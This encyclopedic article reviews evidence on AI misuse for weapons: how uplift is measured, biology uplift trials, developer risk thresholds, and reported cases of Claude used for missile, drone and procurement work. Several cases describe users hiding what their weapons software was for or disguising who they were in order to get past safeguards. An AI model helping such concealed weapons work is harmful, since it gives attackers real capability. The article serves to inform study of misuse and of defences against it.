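# Malicious use of AI for weapons, violence and election manipulation

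## What counts as misuse, and how AI's contribution is measured

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), also called malicious use, occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm or prepare to cause it. People have used AI systems to work on weapons, plan and encourage violence, and manipulate elections. They have mostly used general-purpose systems, which can write text and computer code, make images and answer questions on almost any subject. In 2023, governments discussed the problem at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and asked a group of scientists to review what general-purpose systems can do and what risks they pose.

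*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the review, covers evidence published before December 2025. It describes AI systems that can supply detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Attempts to manipulate people with AI were documented but not yet widespread. For most risks, the reviewers had only limited systematic data on how often harm occurs and how severe it is.

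With so little data, the interpretation of a single case matters a good deal. If the police announce that a suspect used a chatbot, it may have supplied the decisive piece of the plan, or it may have reworded something the suspect had already found with a search engine.

### Misuse and its neighbours

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers a person's messages with text from a language model, an AI model trained on very large amounts of writing. An AI agent uses the same sort of model to take actions, such as creating files, operating websites and handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once people have downloaded it, its developer cannot recall it or see how they use it.

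Bengio and colleagues distinguish misuse from malfunctions, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. A chatbot malfunctions if it gives a home cook a recipe that turns out to be poisonous, and so does an agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative while doing an innocent chore. Whether something is misuse depends on the person's intention, not on how much of the work the AI does. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes hacking operations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In most of them, AI systems carried out or coordinated the attack, while people picked the targets and reviewed the stolen data. These operations still count as misuse because people intended the attacks. Cases are harder to classify when a user begins a long conversation with no violent plan and ends it with one.

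Armies also intend to injure people, so intent to harm does not by itself make a use of AI misuse. Military use that complies with national law and the laws of war is a separate subject. So is ordinary campaigning, and a candidate who uses AI to draft speeches or make openly sponsored advertisements is not misusing it. A campaign misuses AI when it uses it to deceive voters about what someone said or to hide who is speaking to them. The boundary is sometimes unclear, since one government may authorise a weapons programme that another considers illegal.

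Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds flaws in software helps owners repair them, but it also helps intruders exploit them. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner could send a chatbot the same question, so the request alone is often not enough to identify misuse.

Realised harm is injury, death, damage or a changed political outcome that has happened, as opposed to a capability shown in a test. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a test that showed a worrying capability but in which nobody was hurt. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them.

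Counts of actual harm depend on who classifies the cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories into "incidents", where harm has occurred, and "hazards", where it could. One entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), is classed as an incident because attacks involving chatbots caused deaths and damage. The monitor's AI-generated explanation describes AI's role as "pivotal" but doesn't compare the attacks with what the attackers would have achieved without it. Three months later, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) treated the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as still to come. The two can both be right because the OECD entry concerns bombs and attack planning rather than those kinds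 of attack.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have used. An attacker without a chatbot still has search engines, manuals and perhaps a knowledgeable friend, so a test that compares using a chatbot with having no help will make almost any chatbot look dangerous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues therefore define harmful uplift in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

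*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, lists contradictory definitions of "uplift". Researchers at the policy institute RAND count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute defines uplift in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human. In its account of misuse, Anthropic uses the term for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. That is close to what we want to know, but the company has to estimate it because nobody observed how each operation would have gone without AI.

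Even with an agreed baseline there are two ways to do the sum. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio: performance with AI divided by performance without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a difference. A developer estimates the risk that exists without its AI assistant, allowing for how much time the harm takes to cause and how many people would put in that time, and subtracts this from the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place. The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders, as some invented numbers show:

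| Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.009 points | 10 |
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | infinite |

The skilled attacker in the second row gains the least from AI when measured by the ratio, but by far the most when measured by the difference. Twenty extra successes in every hundred attempts do a great deal of harm.

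The last row needs some care. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as an alarm because it means AI has made an incapable person capable. That seems right if the true baseline is zero, but a small trial can record zero successes by chance. If 5% of unaided people would succeed, a group of twenty has a better than one in three chance of producing no successes, and a single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite. The ratio helps detect a change while the numbers are still tiny, and the difference is better for estimating harm. Both are hard to interpret without the baseline.

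### A four-step example

Suppose an attack needs four steps, and an attacker without AI has chances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 of completing them. All four have to work, so the attack's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. If a chatbot raises the first two chances to 0.9, the attack's chance of success rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0405, or about 4%.

A test of only the first two steps would show a huge effect, because the chance of completing both has risen from 20% to 81%. Yet the attack still fails 96 times in 100, mostly at the third step. Even perfect help with the first two steps could not raise the overall chance of success above 5%, whereas raising only the third step's chance to 90% would bring it to 9%. Much of the disagreement about biological weapons concerns similar bottlenecks. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that, however good the advice,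 a novice would still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. This is probably false, because real attackers differ in skill. Suppose the 0.1 is an average across attackers, one in ten of whom always manages the third step while the rest never do. If that capable tenth also manage each of the other steps nine times in ten, about 7% of attacks succeed instead of 1%, even though the average at every step can be unchanged. A chatbot that improved only the novices' first two steps would add no successful attacks, because novices would still fail at the third. So it matters a lot whether AI mostly makes experts more efficient or mostly turns novices into threats, and Bengio and colleagues report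 that this debate is unresolved.

Expected harm also depends on more than the chance of success. It is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that a successful attempt does. Ten attempts a year with a 1% chance of success produce one success per decade on average. If AI raises the chance to 4%, they produce four. If AI also encourages more people to try, so that there are forty attempts a year instead of ten, the average rises to sixteen per decade, but no trial of individual performance would measure the increase in attempts. AI might also change how much harm each success does, either by helping an attacker hurt more people or by leading one to choose an ambitious plan that fails where a crude one would have worked.

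### Where the evidence comes from

AI companies publish threat reports about misuse they found and stopped on their own services. Anthropic's latest covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include influence operations, biological misuse and conventional weapons. The company can read the conversations, which outsiders cannot. But it chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they don't show how common any kind of misuse is. A company also can't see what users do offline or with a competitor's chatbot. It decides what to publish, and it has a reputation to protect.

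Police and court records connect the use of AI to a particular person and act. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, analyses twelve such cases, all violent plots in Europe or North America. These records are biased because they leave out everyone the police never caught. They can also lack detail for a long time. The ICCT's opening example is a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 and who, they allege, used AI in possible preparations for an attack; two months later the details were still secret. Suspects are also unreliable judges of what helped them. A suspect in a New York case involving a home-made bomb on subway tracks claimed to have "used AI" to make it. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network, concludes that AI's specific impact is hard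 to determine in that case, as in its other examples.

Interviews with former members of armed groups reach people who never appear in court or in a company's logs. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher on technology and terrorism, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She had worked on the movement for almost a decade. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), an article on a Maryland state security centre's website, she explains that people rarely talk about the subject and that winning their trust took a long time. This is about as close as research gets to an active terrorist group. But all 27 had left the group and agreed to talk. They may misremember, or have reasons to exaggerate or minimise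 what they did, and they can only guess how a mission would have gone without AI.

That last weakness may partly explain why two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. Juelich found that both factions of Boko Haram used AI for weapons, tactics and the review of past missions. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, found limited evidence that AI significantly improves what terrorists can do. Juelich's finding is mainly about use, while the Center's is mainly about uplift. Juelich's claim about uplift is fairly modest. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the study (2026), AI may so far have helped such groups only with planning and troubleshooting.

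Controlled tests are the only kind of evidence that directly compares what people can do with and without AI. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without it and compare the results, as they have done in several laboratory trials in biology. But Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers set harmless stand-in tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria. Performance on these tasks may not predict performance on the real ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes more practical problems: people in the control group use AI anyway, developers update the model partway through, and the result holds only for the model, task and group of participants tested. Models are also improving so fast that a trial can be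 out of date by the time it is published.

Researchers also disagree about how much proof to require. The same guidelines recommend a strict threshold for announcing a new effect, a 0.5% risk of a false alarm instead of the customary 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% but want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous effect if there is one, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Their priority seems better for safety decisions, and it means that "no significant difference" in a small trial is weak reassurance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol on volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that a detailed description of how AI changes people's work is more useful than a yes or no.

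### Why few known cases may mean little

If ten cases of some kind of misuse are publicly known, there could have been twenty offenders, half of whom were caught, or a thousand, of whom one in a hundred was caught. It is also possible that hundreds of people tried and gave up because the chatbot refused or because they feared the company would report them. In that case, the low number of cases is a reason to keep the safeguards rather than proof that they are unnecessary.

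Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and notes that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may explain the absence of cases, but it could also be that attackers did not need the strongest models, or that they used them without the company noticing.

An independent source can sometimes show which explanation is right. Before Juelich's interviews, the prevailing view was that jihadist groups were slow to take up AI, and HSToday describes the findings as sharply at odds with that view. For that movement, at least, poor detection was a good part of the reason outsiders knew of so little AI use. Open-weight models make detection harder, because people who run them on their own computers leave no record with any company.

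Rising numbers are also hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues point out that an increase in recorded cyberattacks could come from attackers' use of AI or from better detection.

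## Biological weapons: what controlled trials of AI assistance found

The first public tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons were written exercises. In January 2024 RAND published a red-team exercise, in which teams playing the attacker planned a biological attack, some with a language model and others without one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 100 people. AI users' answers were at most slightly more accurate, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

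Both results concern models that are now obsolete, and making a weapon takes much more than a viable plan. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising and can't easily write down. Meanwhile, language models began to outscore specialists on written tests. Chan and colleagues report that on one set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own areas scored 22.1%. It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do anything in a laboratory that they couldn't already do.

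### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block harmful requests.

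Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

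The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) managed this, as did five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four.

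AI looks better on the individual tasks, for which Active Site published these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant among all 153 participants, though the difference in cell growing comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of AI users and 62.5% of the others succeeded at growing cells, which is a significant difference (P = 0.025). Equal numbers of people from each group met the attendance rule, so differences in dropout probably don't explain the result. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. However, with several tasks each tested in two ways,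 one significant result by chance would not be very surprising.

### How much nine successes can reveal

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and they recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. Far fewer people finished, so the trial could detect only very large effects. The researchers calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a completion rate of 6.6% to roughly 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to about 17%. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI having cut completions by three quarters or having more than doubled them.

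The result also depended on a handful of people. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success with the virus were unrelated to success at DNA assembly, about 2% of the internet group should have managed both (12% × 18%). The actual figure was 6.6%, so ability must have been concentrated in a few participants who were good at everything. About nine people in the internet group produced the virus, and five of them also assembled the DNA. About fourteen AI users produced the virus, but only four of them also assembled the DNA. If two more had done so, the AI group would have been ahead on completing both tasks.

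Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible effects and narrows it using the data. They assumed that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, and they allowed for differences in skill between participants. This let the many successes at measuring liquids and growing cells inform the estimates for tasks that few people completed. In this model, AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

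For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because the other results raised the estimate. This is reasonable if help with one laboratory task is evidence of help with another, but that is an assumption. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

They also split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than the control group got that far. These 21 results are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave a modest benefit, and it makes a very large one unlikely.

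Most specialists had expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected predictions from 77 people before the results were known to them. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists were furthest out, at 30% and 40%, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, said 8% and 16%. There were only 17 virologists, so the ranking is uncertain. On learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a huge human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. (The definition required at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and it included laboratory accidents.)

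### Computer tasks and the Los Alamos pilot

Also in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported a much larger effect on work done at a computer, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 biology novices eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either only with AI or only without it.

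AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The effect is still large, and the odds ratio's 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 makes chance an unlikely explanation.

The researchers also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. But the novices without AI also had ample time and still scored poorly.

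The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the problem a test of reading the right literature rather than finding it. An accidental omission from the instructions also makes that result harder to interpret. About 90% of the AI users showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

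The third study had only ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. A second attempt raised the AI group's total to four. The paper gives the other group's final total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's results show what people can do unaided.

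The volunteers' difficulties are more informative than the scores. An early version of the pilot used a model with visual input and spoken output, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the machines did not have. The text-based model in the final version did not have this problem, but some of its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

### Why the results differ

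Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study earned credit for each correct answer, while those in Active Site's study had to get a whole chain of steps right with living material and could fail even with a correct plan if the cells died. This difference alone would make studies like Active Site's show smaller effects from AI assistance.

The usual explanation, that chatbots can provide knowledge but not hands-on skill, has some support but fits the details badly. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show good technique. But AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. It did not help people finish assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in analysis and choosing materials, and where the models often gave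 wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Zhang and colleagues, however, saw their biggest gain on a DNA design problem, where scores were 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it.

Differences between the users may explain part of the gap. The people who attempted that design problem could program, and some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had tested language models before. Active Site's participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Better-trained users might have done better, but heavy users of AI were not significantly more successful at growing cells than light users. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

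The two February studies used much the same models, so the models' age can't explain why the results disagree. It does limit what either study can show about current models. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti would like to see such trials every six months.

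As of December 2026, no public laboratory trial has measured how much a 2026 model helps people, and Chan and colleagues' September review cites none. The closest substitute is a forecast from Parry and colleagues' forecasters. After seeing the 2025 results, they expected 7% of an AI group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Their estimates may be too low this time, since AI has improved faster on written tests than most forecasters expected.

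Some researchers think the laboratory trial is too reassuring. According to an analysis described by Chan and colleagues, the hands-on barriers are overstated, and current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live human virus. That is worrying, but the computer-based tests already measured the accuracy of models' guidance. Only another laboratory trial would settle whether a novice could follow it.

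### Novices or trained scientists?

All three of these studies tested beginners because the need for expertise has been one of the main barriers to biological weapons. Vastly more people lack that expertise than have it, so if AI removed the barrier, the number of people able to attempt an attack would grow enormously. Beginners are also easier to recruit for a study. Their low success rate without AI leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the Los Alamos researchers recommend a task that almost nobody can complete unaided. Active Site's task was so hard that almost nobody completed it with AI either.

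The case for testing trained scientists is that they start much closer to success, so a little help could be enough. They can ask precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices for that reason, whereas specialists would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. States and well-funded groups might gain little in relative terms but more in absolute ones. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* offers some real-world support for looking at scientists, as it concerns researchers whose work could have supported biological weapons.

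Whether AI adds more risk by helping novices or by helping scientists is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how many people in each group would attempt an attack, which nobody knows. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 novices would try, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and ten scientists would try, each with a 1 in 20 chance. If AI doubled everyone's chances, it would add 0.1 expected successes among the novices and 0.5 among the scientists. With 10,000 novices, it would add 1 expected success among the novices, more than among the scientists.

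There is little evidence on whether AI helps experts or novices more. In OpenAI's 2024 test, half the participants had doctorates and half were students. AI raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for those with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience of biology changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but their participants were all near-beginners, so the result provides almost no evidence about professionals.

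Righetti thinks researchers should begin piloting trials with experts now, while admitting that these will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is original, and the research needs closer oversight because it could produce dangerous knowledge. A sensible next step might be to repeat the Active Site trial with biology graduates. They would probably complete the tasks often enough for a moderate effect to show, and they are a more plausible threat than people with no laboratory experience.

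### From trial results to risk thresholds

AI companies can't wait a year for a trial each time they release a model. Several instead set capability thresholds at which they commit to adding safeguards, then look for evidence that a model has reached one. Trials with people have been a small part of that evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude with its safeguards removed.

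Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable, and it contributed to the company's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. According to a summary of the model's *System card* (a developer's published account of how it tested a model), Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold then in force. Under this approach, a company can act once it is no longer confident that a model is safe, even without proof that the model is dangerous.

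Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two thresholds the company now uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, according to that model's system card.

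This need not conflict with the Active Site trial, in which AI gave novices no significant advantage, because Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than the models in the trial, most of the participants lacked even a basic technical background, and Anthropic acts before uplift is certain. Anthropic therefore adds extra protection, such as the classifiers described in its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which pass some biology questions to a less capable model.

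CB-2 is harder to judge. In spring 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in a trial with PhD biologists who had no weapons experience. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the model's system card, reports that no participant wrote a plan that graders judged both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. This result doesn't show how much the plans improved, since a plan could improve greatly and still not be credible. The notes also list weaknesses in the model, including a tendency to overcomplicate designs and trouble telling workable ideas from unworkable ones.

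Anthropic judged that its next model, Claude Mythos 5, had not reached CB-2, but called this a much less clear decision than earlier ones. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September and on Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is available only to approved organisations, while the general public gets the same underlying model with biological safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2.

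In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. There are good reasons for this doubt. One hard step can keep success rare until a new model helps with it, and graders who see one flawed plan after another would have little warning. Automated tests no longer help much, because the strongest models score close to the maximum on many of them. That leaves the opinions of a few experts, and Anthropic did not ask outside organisations to check its chemical and biological assessment of Mythos 5.1.

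The thresholds themselves have also changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to *Section 2* of the notes on Mythos Preview, the company's policy since February 2026 has relied less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This probably reflects the uncertainty of the evidence better, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a company has broken its own rules.

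### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Far less is public about the other weapons that these policies cover. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the sections on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks together take up less than a page, while the biological evaluations take up about twelve. For Mythos 5.1, only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. No trial comparable to the Active Site trial has been published for chemical or nuclear work.

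Published work on chemistry mostly shows what AI systems can do, not how much they help a person. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used an AI model built for drug discovery to list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours. The list doesn't show whether a novice could make any of them. According to the Los Alamos researchers, one reason biology gets more attention than nuclear weapons is that governments can limit access to nuclear material, whereas the starting materials for biological weapons occur in nature and ordinary laboratory equipment is enough to work with them. So better advice may matter less to someone who wants a nuclear weapon, but no published trial has measured this.

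## AI in actual weapons programmes: biological research, missiles and drones

Most of what the public knows about AI in real weapons work comes from one company, Anthropic. In September 2026, it described six cases of people using Claude to work on conventional weapons, and five of scientists using it for research that could support biological ones. As far as the company knows, no private firm had previously published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own service. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators usually piece together secret weapons projects from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company, by contrast, can read an engineer's requests for software but can't see what happens in the workshop.

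An engineer who designs torpedo defences for China's navy is probably obeying Chinese law. Anthropic still counts using Claude for such work as misuse, because its rules forbid weapons design and it does not offer Claude in China.

### Rockets and drones

Only one of the six conventional cases involved firing a weapon. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The company does not name the group. In the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz infers from the context that it is the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen.

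The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and edits software, in place of human programmers. Its members ran several copies at once. One wrote the software that steers and steadies a missile in flight, another did research, and a third checked that code. The members hid what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

The group then fired a guided rocket in a field test. The test appears to have failed, because within hours members were asking Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. The fault could have been in software that Claude helped to write or in an unrelated part of the rocket, and Anthropic does not report which. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, but admits that it saw little of the overall programme. Closing the accounts may not have stopped the work, since the group had already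 built simulation tools that run without Claude.

From mid-May 2026, a Russian team used Claude Code to write and test software for a swarm of small attack drones, and got as far as loading software onto real circuit boards. Anthropic assesses that the team's members were freelancers with ties to a regional university, who took civilian and military jobs and were not part of the Russian state. They designed the drones to choose their own targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. They trained the drones' recognition software on footage of combat in Ukraine, and their demonstrations repeatedly used a strike point in the Donetsk region.

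They also ran the software in simulation, but Anthropic describes no flight by a real drone. The team claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other Russian funders, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the team had done only ordinary freelance work, so nothing in those eight would have raised suspicion.

### Documents, targeting software and purchasing

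The three Chinese cases involved a lot of paperwork. In the first, Anthropic found a user preparing documents for a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages. After each draft, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer, then fixed the weaknesses it pointed out. Claude also wrote parts of the control software and used public information to compare the design with American systems. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence industry, but Anthropic thinks the user was connected with a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to gain the navy's support. Anthropic could not identify the firm and does not report whether anyone approved the proposal.

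Another user in China built software for planning attacks on an opponent's radars and air defences, mostly by jamming them. The software had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including major air bases and a command bunker. Anthropic assesses that the user was a defence researcher linked to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher also connected the software to a different AI model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not see how it was used. The conversations show which weapons the researcher was interested in, but not whether the software would be useful in a war.

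The third Chinese user collected intelligence about weapons but did not design any. This person claimed to be an editor leading a team of three, and used Claude to gather public information about foreign directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with microwaves or other beams. Claude drafted briefings for senior Chinese leaders and helped compile a 23-page report on one foreign military's programmes. The user also tried to work out which company supplied a particular component. The briefings and report were finished, but Anthropic cannot know who read them or whether the guesses about the supplier were right.

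A Russian purchasing case was probably the hardest to spot, because each request looked like ordinary office work. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes, write tender documents and merge spreadsheets. Much of this ran automatically and replaced what Anthropic describes as the manual work of a procurement clerk. The goods had both civilian and military uses, and one project was a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit. The manager also used Claude to write briefings for their director on how the purchases would evade European trade controls, and these briefings gave the manager away.

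In this case too, the company saw only the correspondence. Some orders cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers, but the company could not confirm the final customer for others. The user said one order had already shipped. If so, this clerical work may have had more practical effect than the missile software.

### What AI replaced

In the four cases that involved building weapons or their software, the users already understood the hardware and had access to it. Anthropic found that they used Claude to write and refine software for it. The other two users were a purchasing manager and an intelligence editor who used Claude for their normal jobs. None of the six cases involved an amateur learning to build a missile from a chatbot. Claude did work that the users would otherwise have done themselves or given to programmers, analysts and clerks.

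How much that kind of help matters depends on whether a group could write the software without it. A hypothetical missile programme might need two years of software work followed by four years of everything else. If AI made the software work ten times faster, the programme would take 4.2 years instead of six. This is a useful saving, but most of the time would still go on building and testing. A group with no programmers and no way to hire any might never have finished the software on its own, so AI could allow it to build a guided rocket instead of an unguided one.

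It isn't clear which of these descriptions fits the Yemeni group. Anthropic reports that Claude took the place of human software engineers, but doesn't say whether the group could have found any. AI more likely saved the Chinese military researcher time, since a national defence institute can presumably recruit programmers. Both assessments of uplift are estimates.

The pattern may also partly reflect which cases Anthropic chose to publish. A beginner who asks how to build a rocket and gives up after a few refusals would not make a notable case study. So the six cases are good evidence that skilled people find AI useful for weapons work, but they do little to establish that unskilled people don't.

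### Tests in simulation

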